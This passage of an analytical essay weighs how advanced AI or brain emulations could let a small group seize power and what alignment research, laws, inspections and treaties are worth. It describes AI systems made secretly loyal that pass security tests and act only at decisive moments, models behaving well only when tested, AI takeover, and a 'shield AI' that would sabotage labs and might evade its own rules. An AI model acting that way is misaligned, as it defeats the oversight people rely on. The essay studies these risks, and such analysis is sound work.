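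He might try to get both advantages by training a model to imitate a loyal person from her letters and messages. Like the diary model, it would be accurate on the subjects she wrote about but unreliable on everything else. Some people want emulations because we know roughly what to expect from a trustworthy human and have no comparable experience with AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* describes the hope that emulations could "scale trusted human cognition" during a critical period.

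Copies of one AI model would also share any flaw in their training, just as copies of one bodyguard would all turn disloyal in the same situation. Better methods of training and testing would help any owner find such flaws, including one who planned to seize power illegally.

### *AI-Enabled Coups*

The fullest account of the scenario with AI in place of emulations is *AI-Enabled Coups*, from the research group Forethought. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. As described earlier, rulers are held in check because a coup needs willing soldiers and officials. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI able to do those people's jobs would remove the need to win them over.

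They describe three routes, which a plotter could combine. The first is open loyalty to one person. A head of state replaces soldiers, police and civil servants with AI systems that answer to him personally, saying that they are cheaper or that the country faces an emergency. Each replacement may be legal. By the time he ignores an election result, the people who might have refused his orders no longer hold posts where refusing would matter.

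On the second route, someone inside an AI company makes its systems secretly loyal to him, while they appear to work normally for everyone else. Customers, perhaps including the armed forces, buy the systems and put them in important positions. The systems pass their security tests and act for him only at decisive moments. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, the loyalty might also pass from one generation to the next without further human help.

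Emulations would be much less suited than AI to hidden loyalty. Everyone would know whose bodyguard had been scanned, and no rival general would accept a thousand copies of that bodyguard on his staff. An AI model from a respected company has no public allegiance, so an institution that would never admit a known partisan might install it everywhere. But a hidden loyalty has to escape detection by people who may be looking for it. Today an AI company has many employees who might notice something wrong and speak up, though that protection weakens as AI takes over their work.

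The third route is exclusive access. A few executives or officials have AI that is much better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and breaking into computers, and they keep it to themselves. They could use it to gain influence gradually, without any soldiers on their side at first. This route is closest to the emulation scenario. Shulman's secret government project with a six-month lead would be an example.

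The first two routes depend on governments handing over much of their armed forces and administration to AI. Armies usually take years to buy new equipment, and soldiers who saw machines replacing them would have time to object. War or fear of a rival could shorten the process. The third route could begin sooner because it needs only a gap in capability, but the plotters would still have to turn their plans into physical control of streets, ports and barracks.

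A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, because he can't easily use humans to control the AI systems while he is replacing those humans. If the systems have goals of their own, he has made it easier for them to take power. The commenter therefore disagreed that a human takeover would reduce the chances of an AI takeover and of no takeover equally, and thought attempted coups would mostly replace futures in which nobody takes over. If a plotter did succeed and the systems gave him control of the country, that would be surprising evidence that alignment had worked.

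This is a good reason for a plotter to hesitate, but it is less reassuring for everyone else, because a failed coup of this kind could leave the country under AI systems that nobody controls. It also makes premise 4 less certain in the AI version than in the emulation version, where the plotter can fill his army with copies of a friend whose loyalty he has tested, at least until someone can reliably train a model to be loyal.

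### Whether AI progress is starting to feed itself

Premise 1 fails if an intelligence explosion comes first. That possibility was a matter of speculation for most of this argument's history, but by 2026 economists had begun trying to measure it. In a paper dated 15 September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up even though the number of human researchers, the computing power for training, and other outside inputs stay the same.

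The loop works as follows. Better algorithms let a company train a more capable model with the same chips. The more capable model does more of the research, and the research produces better algorithms. At each step, economists measure the strength of the effect by an elasticity, the percentage change in the output for a 1 percent change in the input. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives the condition for acceleration:

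(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

If the product is below 1, each round of improvement adds proportionally less than the last, so progress slows unless people add more researchers or chips. If it is above 1, progress accelerates.

They estimate the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They use about 6.5 for the third, with capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests. The middle term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

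To see whether it does, they compare two models made by the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's researchers said in an April 2026 survey that a newer Claude model made them four times as productive. If none of that gain came before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, productivity rose about 9 percent per point, well short of the 15 percent threshold. Crossing it over the same 16 points would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a separate 2026 survey by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

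The threshold is much less certain than the comparison suggests. Each point has to add about 31 percent if the return to research is 0.5 instead of 1, but only 8 percent if it is 2, and the fourfold survey figure would already meet that. The return may be lower at present. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than the estimate assumes. Yet 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is increasing. They conclude that AI progress is probably not self-sustaining yet but might become so soon.

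Other evidence is mixed. According to Anthropic staff, the company's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025. In May 2026 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that some AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Outside forecasters were more cautious in August 2025, when experts gave a 20 percent chance, and people with strong forecasting records an 8 percent chance, that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029. Much has happened since those forecasts, but most of the recent evidence comes from companies describing their own products.

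Researchers also need computers for experiments, and past improvements in algorithms have come alongside ever larger training runs. If algorithms can't improve without larger runs, a million AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips. Building data centers has also met local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. And AI may get very good at improving its scores on research benchmarks without getting much better at anything else.

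After the threshold is crossed, the loop could take years rather than weeks to produce an explosion, or it could run into one of these bottlenecks after a spurt. *Foom & Doom 1* predicted a sudden jump from a new kind of AI. These calculations cannot rule that out, because they extrapolate from the present kind. The evidence favors fast but not explosive progress for the AI systems that companies are now building.

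That could change with little warning. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how feedback competes with the growing difficulty of research, and finds that a system can pass the point of self-amplification before any acceleration becomes visible. Progress can also be rapid without self-amplification, so speed alone is a poor test for it. When several organizations share their improvements, AI research as a whole can amplify itself even if none of them could do so alone. A company that stopped sharing to pull ahead would then lose the improvements that were speeding it up, unless it was large enough to sustain the loop by itself.

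## Why alignment research keeps its value when takeoff is slow

On one view, alignment research matters only if an intelligence explosion is likely. In an explosion, a company's experimental program could become able to take over the world within days, and any mistake in its goals would then be permanent, so somebody would have to solve alignment before the company switched it on. If progress is fast but not explosive, engineers can release a flawed system, see what goes wrong and repair the next version.

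An intelligence explosion would make alignment harder and leave less time for it. But slower growth could also produce AI that people can't control, or that only a few selfish people control.

### Gradual growth to a dangerous size

Over decades, many AI systems could together become powerful enough to threaten people, even if none of them improved itself within weeks. Suppose parents could make each generation of children slightly healthier and cleverer than the last. There would be no "first superhuman", but engineered people would come to run most companies and ministries and own most of the wealth. Eventually they could take the rest by force. Whether ordinary people kept their homes would depend on what the engineered people cared about. If AI systems take over work and authority in the same way, what happens to people will depend on those systems' goals.

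Kulveit and colleagues argue that incremental AI progress could end in an existential catastrophe without any single transformative advance. Institutions serve people partly because voters and regulators make them, and partly because people do the work. Tax clerks who live in the district they serve, for example, have some reason to treat it decently. Once AI replaces the clerks, that reason disappears unless the designers build an equivalent into the AI. Obedience would not be enough, because people without wages would still lose influence if every company's AI faithfully maximized that company's profit.

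*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, observes that they explicitly or implicitly assume uninterrupted progress in AI. In one scenario, AI systems come to orchestrate society and people never challenge them. A slow loss of control is far from certain, because people do challenge new technology through strikes, lawsuits and protests against data centers. But this resistance works best while the economy still needs the people involved.

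Better computer security might not help much either. In *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, Mass Driver suggested that even if people secured key industrial resources, a moderately superintelligent AI might understand political leaders well enough to steer them.

Mass Driver's stopgap, the "shield AI", would itself need alignment. Its goal would be to keep the world looking roughly as it does now and to destroy AIs that grew too powerful too quickly. It would have fixed limits on how much it could seize of several thousand kinds of resources. Mass Driver noticed that if there is a hard limit on how capable AI can get, and the shield came close to it, humanity might be unable to remove the shield even after building a better AI and wanting to switch it on. A mistake in the shield's goals could then last as long as one made in an intelligence explosion.

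### More than one chance to get it right

Gradual change does give people more chances to correct mistakes. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft restricted it within days. If AI always improves in small steps, perhaps no single release will have to be perfect.

A slow takeoff gives developers time to repair flaws in AI systems, but they still need methods for finding those flaws. The extra time is enough only if people can contain every failure at every stage. Suppose one generation of AI systems in ten has a dangerous flaw, and developers repair 90 percent of these flaws before they do irreversible harm. Each generation then carries a 1 percent risk of such harm, and the total risk over 50 generations is about 40 percent. If developers repair 99 percent of the flaws, the total falls to about 5 percent.

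The most dangerous flaws may be the hardest to find, since a model may behave well only when it detects a test. If a weak system tries to take over and fails, its developers learn about weak systems but still have no experience with one strong enough to succeed.

People may also see a flaw but be unable to fix it without causing too much harm. By the time a trend is clearly bad, hospitals may depend on the systems and pension funds may own shares in the companies that make them. People could therefore lose control in practice many years before any AI used force.

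Which behaviors get corrected also depends on who does the correcting. If a selfish ruler's AI soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, he would see the refusal as a flaw, and trial and error would help him remove it.

### Emulated researchers would build the next AI

A world run by brain emulations would probably need alignment research before long, even though its workers are people with human values. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon called emulation "not a stable state". If human researchers can design an AI with general human abilities, emulated researchers can do it faster. Emulation therefore leads to AI unless something permanently stops the research.

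Salamon named four outcomes she considered stable: totalitarianism, human extinction, a controlled intelligence explosion and an uncontrolled one. A selfish owner of emulations might bring about totalitarianism by banning AI research and enforcing the ban with loyal copies. Alignment research would then lose most of its use, but only because the catastrophe had already happened. Until his hold on power was secure, he would be under pressure to build AI himself before a rival did.

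Salamon thought emulation would probably improve the odds of a good outcome. With a four-year lead, like the one the United States had with the nuclear bomb, emulated researchers running at a thousand times human speed would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures.

That figure counts only thinking time. If a fifth of the time in safety research is spent waiting for experiments, faster thinking can make the research at most five times faster, and the four-year lead equals about 20 years of ordinary research. A 30-day training run would feel like 82 years to someone running at a thousand times human speed. Salamon saw an advantage in emulations speeding up along with computers, because they could keep track of the AI programs they were testing, but they would still have to wait for each experiment to finish before learning from it.

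*Superintelligence 27*, another of the reading group's summaries of Bostrom's book, gives further reasons why the step from emulations to AI might be safer than the step from humans to AI. The new AI would enter a world that already had many fast minds, so its arrival should be less explosive. Control is also probably easier when the controllers think more like the AI. But the summary leaves unclear whether two transitions would be safer than one.

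Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, and that the transition to emulation carries a 15 percent risk of its own. Developing emulation first is then safer overall only if it cuts the later risk from AI to below about 18 percent. Competent emulated researchers might manage that, but they could do it more easily if they started with sound alignment theory.

Emulation could also extend the leader's lead. *Superintelligence 27* counts this as an advantage because the leader could develop AI with little disturbance, but a selfish leader could use that time to choose the AI's goals. Salamon was aware of this problem and joked that Big Brother could restart people from saved files to keep their goals the way he wanted.

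She was least certain that anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation requires hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in all three also speeds up brain-like AI. Funding emulation research could therefore hasten the AI that emulation was supposed to make safer.

### Selecting for ability changes values

The owner of an emulation will want a smarter one. Salamon compared the brain's code to spaghetti code, a programmer's term for tangled code, but an owner could still try many random changes and copy whichever version scored best on a test. She warned that minds edited this way "can become inhuman fast".

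A test of ability doesn't measure kindness, so selection can change kindness without anyone noticing. Suppose an owner makes 1,000 altered versions of an engineer and keeps the best, about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If kindness has a correlation of −0.2 with test scores among these versions, the expected change in kindness is the correlation times the gain in score:

−0.2 × 3.2 = −0.64 standard deviations

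If each round added the same amount of new variation, the engineer's successor after five rounds would be about 3.2 standard deviations less kind than she was, where a standard deviation is the spread among the versions in one round. Even with no correlation, kindness would drift at random, and after 25 rounds it would typically be about five standard deviations above or below where it started.

The people who volunteer to be emulated first may be less cautious than most about changing their own values. If early scanning destroys the brain and often fails, they will be people who tolerate high risks. An emulation that experiments on itself must also be willing to create many mentally damaged copies.

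An owner could reduce the drift by working slowly and giving each improved version years of subjective time to check its successor. But a rival who skipped the checks would get ahead. Research on how to alter a mind without altering its goals would help, and would apply to AI systems that redesign themselves as well as emulations.

One objection is that values have always changed. Few people now value honor as the ancient Greeks did, and they don't feel robbed of it. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* notes that Hanson answers such worries by asking whether his critics oppose all change. It concedes his point that preventing all harmful drift would take an absurd amount of power, and that many attempts would end in stagnation.

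But people can object to some changes in values without objecting to all of them. The Greeks' descendants argued about honor and found other things to care about. If emulations lost all interest in friendship because friendless workers scored better, the change would not have come about through argument.

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff* generously assumes that AI is moderately nice, that experiments on weaker systems are informative, and that good defenses stop any attempted intelligence explosion. It still argues that somebody would have to solve hard alignment problems early, because the minds that care about anything subtle must agree on safeguards while they are still the strongest. If they wait even one calendar year, fast minds may go through hundreds or thousands of subjective years of selection, and the minds that remain may no longer want safeguards.

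### Methods that take time to develop

A slow takeoff also gives a reason to wait, because later researchers will have better tools and real systems to study, while today's researchers have to guess. A commenter on *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff* imagined someone in 1712 who saw the first steam engines and wanted to make sure the technology turned out well. That person might have foreseen engines in mills, ships and trains, but not all the consequences.

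*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a forum discussion, raises the related problem that institutions and policies designed today might be irrelevant by the time they are needed. During a slow takeoff, AI that is capable but not yet superhuman would transform the economy and society, and perhaps the AI research community most of all.

These objections are strong against detailed plans, since a safety method designed for one kind of AI may fail on the next, but weaker against general theory, which often takes a long time to develop. Suppose a theory needs 20 years of work and the takeoff lasts ten. Researchers who start when the takeoff begins will finish ten years after it ends, unless AI assistants at least double their pace. To rely on that help, they would need a way to tell whether the assistants were working honestly, which is part of the theory they are still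 developing.

Competition is another reason to have methods ready. Suppose a careful developer takes three months to make each new design safe, while an equal rival deploys the design at once and the number of running copies doubles every three months. One delay leaves the careful developer with a third of their combined copies. Four delays, a year in all, leave it with about 6 percent. If earlier research had cut each delay to two weeks, it would still have about 40 percent after four, so it could act responsibly without losing most of its share.

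Early alignment work may also speed up AI, because more reliable systems are more useful. A project that brings safety methods forward by two years and dangerous AI by one is a mistake if the extra safety work would still not be enough and the lost year could have gone to something else, even though the project seems to gain a year. People who agree about the danger of AI can therefore disagree about a particular project.

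In the forum thread *What are the top priorities in a slow takeoff multipolar*, one participant called current alignment research a top priority whether takeoff is fast and one power wins or slow and several powers remain. That seems right for questions that don't depend on a particular system's design, such as how to check for hidden goals or what an AI should do when given an illegal order. Work on the faults of particular models can more often wait until those models exist.

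### What obedience gives a selfish operator

Alignment research might make the selfish-control scenario worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) uses the term "alignment target" for the group whose goals an AI is supposed to share, such as its designers or users. If the target is one selfish man, better alignment gives him more power.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes what AI adds to its user's power with a schematic formula:

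C_eff = f(C_user, C_AI, X)

In the formula, C_eff is what the user can do with the AI's help, C_user is what he can do alone, C_AI is the AI's own capability, and X is the AI's outside access. The result can be harmful even if the AI always does what its user intends. The formula contains no numbers, but it suggests why rulers are a special case. A head of state can give an AI access to tax records, weapons and police files, so the same obedient model may add far more to his power than to a lone criminal's.

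Censorship is a simple example. *Position* (2026), a paper on alignment as a censor's toolkit, argues that the techniques can serve any purpose. A dictator could stop chatbots from mentioning a massacre with the same techniques developers use to stop them from spreading hate speech and dangerous instructions.

Alignment research would help a selfish operator less if he could get obedient AI without it. Almost every customer wants an AI that does what it is told, so companies will pay for research on obedience whether or not charities do. An owner of emulations needs the research even less, because he can copy someone who is already loyal. Public research would mainly help an operator who was in a hurry or could not afford his own researchers. It would also give courts, police forces and rival states more reliable AI, but this would help them against him only if their AI were about as capable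 as his.

But unreliable AI has one advantage for everyone else, which is that a plotter who can't trust his AI soldiers has reason to hesitate. Researchers would remove that reason if they made AI reliably obedient and published the method.

Suppose research on obedience lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 10 to 6 percent and raises the chance of a human takeover from 5 to 8 percent. The total falls from 15 to 14 percent, so the research helps slightly if the two outcomes are equally bad. It does net harm if a human takeover is more than a third worse than an AI takeover. If the risk were split differently between the two, the same research could easily be clearly beneficial or harmful.

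*Misalignment or misuse?* argues that even if a perfectly aligned AI would, by definition, do whatever its operators want, it doesn't follow that alignment work in practice makes misuse more likely. Alignment comes in degrees, and some degree of it might prevent an AI takeover without making catastrophic misuse likely. However, the paper acknowledges that a very powerful AI may need to obey only one bad order to cause a catastrophe.

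### Obedience, law and concern for everyone

An AI that obeys every order and an AI that refuses to help with a coup are both aligned, but with different targets. Three possible aims call for partly different research.

| Aim | Response to an order to seize power illegally | Research that mainly serves it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obedience to an owner | Helps | Following instructions, accepting correction | The owner may be selfish |
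| Loyalty to law | Refuses | Recognizing illegal orders, resisting attempts to train refusals away | Rulers can change the law |
| Concern for everyone | Refuses and may oppose him | Learning what many people want, weighing their interests | Mistakes may be hard to correct |

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the people they work for. The idea comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. Human agents have their own duty to obey the law, so an employer can't escape blame by having an employee commit a crime.

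*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) likewise recommends training an agent to be loyal to its principal, the person it acts for, except when the action would break the law. Loyalty here is stricter than helpfulness. An agent might buy what its user asked for, within the user's limits, while some of the benefit of the deal secretly goes elsewhere. The user may never notice a loss, but agency law would still count this as harm. An agent trained as the paper recommends would give its user the full benefit of its work and still refuse to help with a crime.

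This combination could obstruct a coup, because most coups include a plainly illegal step, such as ignoring an election result. An AI army would not need a complete theory of justice to refuse to take part in that step. But a patient ruler could change the courts and the constitution first, and a law-following AI might then help him enforce the new rules. Researchers would have to decide whether such a system should recognize limits on how the law can change, and those limits would be a political choice.

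Refusals also have to withstand an owner who tries to remove them. Someone with a model's weights and enough computing power may be able to retrain it until it stops refusing. An early emulation would be too hard to edit this way, but its owner could scan someone with less of a conscience instead.

An AI's concern for everyone would protect people even under bad laws, but it would also be the hardest of these aims to get right. People disagree about what is good for them, and an AI that acted on its own view of their interests might be wrong. An obedient system lets its owner correct such a mistake, while a system that resists retraining by a selfish owner may also resist repair by a decent one. Better engineering alone may not remove this conflict between two kinds of safety.

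Some research serves all three aims. A method for finding hidden goals lets a court's inspectors discover that an army's AI is secretly loyal to a general. It also lets the general discover that his AI plans to refuse an illegal order. Who benefits depends on who has the method and access to the systems.

A selfish owner will pay for research on obedience and hidden goals, but he has little reason to pay for an AI that refuses his orders. A charity or government worried about such owners therefore probably adds more by funding research on AIs that refuse unlawful orders, and by giving independent inspectors tools to check for secret loyalties.

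### What the work is worth

An invented example shows how much a slow takeoff contributes to the case for alignment research. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a fast takeoff, and that a research program is worth 10 units if takeoff is fast and 4 if it is slow. It is worth less in the slow case because other people have more time to do the work and to correct mistakes. The expected value is

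0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 3 + 2.8 = 5.8

The slow case accounts for 2.8 of the 5.8 units, or 48 percent. Someone who counted only the intelligence explosion would put the program's value at 3 units.

| Assumption | Chance of fast takeoff | Worth if fast | Worth if slow | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 30% | 10 | 4 | 5.8 |
| An explosion is unlikely | 5% | 10 | 4 | 4.3 |
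| Research can do little in an explosion | 30% | 2 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Later researchers would do most of the slow-case work anyway | 30% | 10 | 1 | 3.7 |
| The work mainly helps selfish operators if takeoff is slow | 30% | 10 | −5 | −0.5 |

If alignment research is worth 4 units in a slow takeoff and 10 in a fast one, its expected value is at least 4 however likely a fast takeoff is. Estimates of its value in a slow takeoff matter more than the chance of a fast one. With a 30 percent chance of a fast takeoff, and a value of 10 if one happens, the expected value is negative if the research is worth less than about −4.3 in a slow takeoff. This could plausibly happen with research that only made AI more obedient, but it is much less likely with research on lawful refusal.

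A program with a positive value may still be a worse use of money than another program. Suppose the same sum spent on laws and institutions is worth 1 unit in a fast takeoff and 7 in a slow one. At a 30 percent chance of a fast takeoff, spending it that way has an expected value of 5.2, slightly less than the 5.8 for alignment. If the chance is below 25 percent, laws and institutions are the better use of the money.

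## Other ways to prevent a small group from taking control

Funding could go toward laws and institutions that govern who gets emulated, who owns the machines, what rights copies have and how inspectors check computing sites. Most of these rules would make it less likely that a few people control the first emulations (premise 2) or that they turn an advantage into lasting control (premise 4). Some of the rules would also interfere with one another.

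### Emulating many different people at once

If the first emulations came from a thousand people, each controlling their own copies, premise 2 would be false at the start. Supporters of emulation have imagined a project that scans 1,000 of the best engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and businesspeople. If a few turned out to be sociopaths, the others could stop them.

The safeguard works only if somebody counts the copies, and the time available to act depends on how fast the copies double. Suppose three of the thousand are ruthless and double their copies every month, while the other 997 make none. The three families will outnumber everyone else after a little over eight months. With yearly doubling, that takes more than eight years.

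Emulating many different people is also expensive, because each of them has to be scanned, while copying someone already scanned requires no further scanning. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, with components costing $1 billion to $2 billion in total. Scanning a thousand people in ten years would take a hundred such sets, or $100 billion to $200 billion, even if the microscopes lasted the whole decade.

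The post also estimates that running one emulation at human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. At 20,000 each, a thousand emulations would use half of the world's supply at the end of 2026, which the post projects will be equivalent to 40 million H100s. A private owner would be tempted to scan a few people and copy the best, so a government that wanted emulations of many different people would probably have to pay for them.

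Careful selection can reduce variety too. *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (Shulman, 2012) says it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, humane, and loyal to the existing order or the human population. Testers who selected for these traits would get better people, but those people would also be more alike. People chosen for loyalty to the existing order might be slow to resist a president who abused it.

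### Spreading ownership of machines and scans

A law could limit any one owner's share of the world's computing hardware, or give every scanned person ownership of his own file. Like a tax on capital, both rules would make premise 2 less likely to hold and domination through wealth harder. A commenter on *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?* pointed out that competition regulators, such as Britain's Monopolies and Mergers Commission, already act as a check on companies that grow too powerful, and said that such bodies had so far hampered Microsoft's work on machine intelligence without crippling it.

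A limit on ownership works only if the owners are independent. If nobody may own more than 5 percent of the hardware, eleven owners who cooperate can still control 55 percent. Owning shares also doesn't give people control of the machines. Even if a data-center company had a million small shareholders, its directors and engineers would still decide what ran there.

Separating the scans from the computers might help more. A foundation could keep the scans encrypted and release copies only to licensed sites, so that a plotter would need accomplices at both the foundation and a site. But a single leaked file would defeat this. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) similarly argues that other countries can fairly easily notice reactors and centrifuges crossing a border, but that very little can stop an AI model from spreading once its developer openly releases it.

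Public ownership raises the question of which public body should be in charge. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, summarizes a workshop at which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel compared control by a small group of wise people with control by everyone. Goertzel thought the present system resembled the first, but with corporate and military leaders who had not been chosen for their wisdom. He preferred democratic control. Wiley doubted that minorities would be safe if a majority directed the world's AI. With a single public owner, whoever won the next election would also control all the machines. It would be safer to have several public owners, under courts that none of them appointed alone.

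### Legal persons and shared votes

If emulations were legal persons, nobody could lawfully own, sell or delete them. Owners would lose their unwilling workers, which weakens premise 2, and much of the mistreatment behind premise 5 would be a crime. But devoted copies, the workers most useful in a coup, would choose to stay.

If every copy could vote, a rich person could gain votes by copying himself. *3. Uploading* proposes that all copies of a person share the original's one vote, along with the original if he survives the scan. A billionaire who made a million copies of himself would still have one vote, which the copies could divide into fractions or cast together by majority. The copies could still campaign, though, and since they don't tire, a million of them might persuade more than a million other people to vote his way.

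The post applies the same rule to human rights and moral worth, where it works much less well. A right not to be tortured can't be divided among a million copies. If a million copies shared one right to life, their owner might legally be able to delete all but one of them. A better law would protect every copy fully and divide only the vote. Even then, copies that had lived apart for fifty years could reasonably object that they were now different people.

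*3. Uploading* predicts that people will demand these rights before they agree to be scanned. It also argues that technically advanced societies have to be fairly equal, because a few angry people with the right skills can do enormous damage. A commenter replied that the authorities could power down emulated troublemakers or copy them less often. That reply is strong if an owner can already shut emulations down, so the rights would need to be in force before the first emulations start running.

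Rights can also conflict with safety. *3. Uploading* suggests banning some uses of copying and speed, or allowing them only to emulations that give up mental privacy or accept close supervision. But watching someone's thoughts is one of the wrongs that Bradley and Saad list. One compromise would be to inspect anyone who wanted a thousand copies, but not a person with only one.

### Inspecting large computing sites

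Early emulations would be hard to hide because they would use so much power. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so the 20,000 needed for one emulation would use 14 megawatts before cooling. A thousand emulations would need 14 gigawatts, about as much as a dozen large nuclear reactors produce. Inspectors who found such sites early could prevent a group from gaining a secret lead, which would undermine premise 4.

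The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, has studied how inspectors might check that parties are keeping an agreement about AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists three goals: tracking where AI chips are, verifying that they are not being used for large-scale training, and certifying tests of AI models. The low-tech method is to send people to count the chips and look for tampering.

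Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for inspections. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Brain emulations would be harder to detect than missiles, because the same rack of computers can run a weather forecast or an emulation.

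Checks on training would also miss much of the danger, because an owner can run a million copies of a finished emulation without training anything. Inspectors would have to find out what was running on the chips and who was giving it orders. If engineers later made emulations run on a thousandth of the computing power, 20,000 chips could run a thousand of them, so counting chips would work best in the first few years.

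Inspection restrains private groups more than governments. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that better government surveillance makes it harder for private AI developers to stay hidden. A president who planned to seize power could use the same surveillance to find and close his rivals' sites. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) recommends preparing ways to verify agreements, but also advises policymakers to weigh the danger of uncontrolled progress against the possible abuse of government powers. Inspectors who reported to several countries would be harder for one ruler to control.

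### Agreements between states

Rival governments might agree to limit emulations. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) discussed regulating both emulations and AI designed from scratch. Opponents of regulation had argued that competition between countries would defeat it, and some pointed to failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined how intelligent software differs from those weapons.

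Shulman and Armstrong (2011) concluded that states would gain more from arms control for AI than for nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to achieve. They would gain more because nuclear deterrence has been fairly stable, so one more nuclear power is not an overwhelming threat. The first five nuclear powers held their first tests in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the later ones still got a usable deterrent. With AI, a lead of a few months might be enough to disarm other states. Every state would also be in danger if another's project went wrong.

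An AI agreement is harder to verify than a nuclear one because bombs need rare materials and large, specialized equipment, whereas AI needs only researchers and computers, which inspectors would have to monitor throughout each country. AI also brings profits and medical advances long before it becomes dangerous, so a ban would be unpopular without strong evidence of a near-term threat. Shulman and Armstrong think an agreement to develop AI more slowly and share the benefits has better prospects than a ban. The last difficulty they raise is enforcement, since other states can punish a country after it breaks a nuclear agreement, but a country that has secretly set off an intelligence explosion may be too strong to punish.

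Treaties are easier to enforce if there is no intelligence explosion. Suppose inspectors and their governments take six months to discover a violation and respond. A cheat whose emulations double every month will have 64 times as many by then, but one whose emulations double every year will have only about 1.4 times as many. Treaties are therefore easiest to enforce when growth is slow, which is also when premise 4 was already doubtful.

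Selfish rulers also have less reason to sign a treaty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligent AI. In the emulation scenario, the danger is that somebody keeps control, and each ruler may hope to be that person. A treaty would therefore have to rely on each ruler's fear that someone else will win.

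The history of nuclear arms control gives reasons for both optimism and pessimism about a treaty on emulations. Asterisk's *The puzzle of non-proliferation* argues that only nine states have nuclear weapons because most of the others weighed the costs and benefits and decided against them. But emulated workers would be profitable, unlike nuclear weapons. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) reports that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year as part of a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. That summer they settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests. A treaty on emulations might require permanent access to a country's most secret data centers.

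Several people have nevertheless drafted agreements for AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers model wording based on arms-control precedents and leaves many inspection details for later, as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty did. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a speaker named Aaron discusses imposing sanctions on violators and even destroying their infrastructure. He admits that inspectors may struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

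Another idea is an international monopoly on advanced AI research, modeled on the Baruch Plan, America's 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says such proposals face some of the same obstacles as proposals to control atomic energy. A monopoly on emulation would also put a few officials in charge of the world's only emulations, which is the situation premise 2 describes.

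### The shield AI

In 2010, Mass Driver proposed a "shield AI" that would stop anyone from gaining a decisive lead, which would defeat premise 4. It would give researchers time to build an AI that reliably did what humanity wanted. The shield would monitor perhaps a few thousand AI researchers. If one of them came too close to building a dangerous system, the shield might cut off the laboratory's electricity or, in a worse case, destroy the equipment with an incendiary or electromagnetic weapon.

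Mass Driver thought a machine that shields against dangerous AI would need fewer safeguards than one allowed to reorganize billions of lives. It would stop acting once it had cut the chance of a dangerous AI to a low level, such as 0.1 percent a year, or had used up its quota of any one resource. At that rate, the risk over a century would still be almost 10 percent. An attacker could also provoke the shield into using up a quota and then proceed unopposed.

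One commenter objected that the shield would need a worldwide spying network and the means to enforce its decisions in countries that resisted. The commenter added that the shield would tend to get around its own rules, since they would obstruct its main goal. Mass Driver replied that three good satellites and a decent hacking program might be enough, and that the programmers could make some instructions unchangeable.

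Another commenter said it is surprisingly difficult to define "stop" for a machine that influences the world just by existing. Mass Driver suggested that the shield could predict where the world's water would be if it acted and if it did nothing, over periods from seconds to years. Any water whose position differed would count as under its control. The shield would have to predict its own effects accurately, and a programmer would have to decide which of countless small differences mattered.

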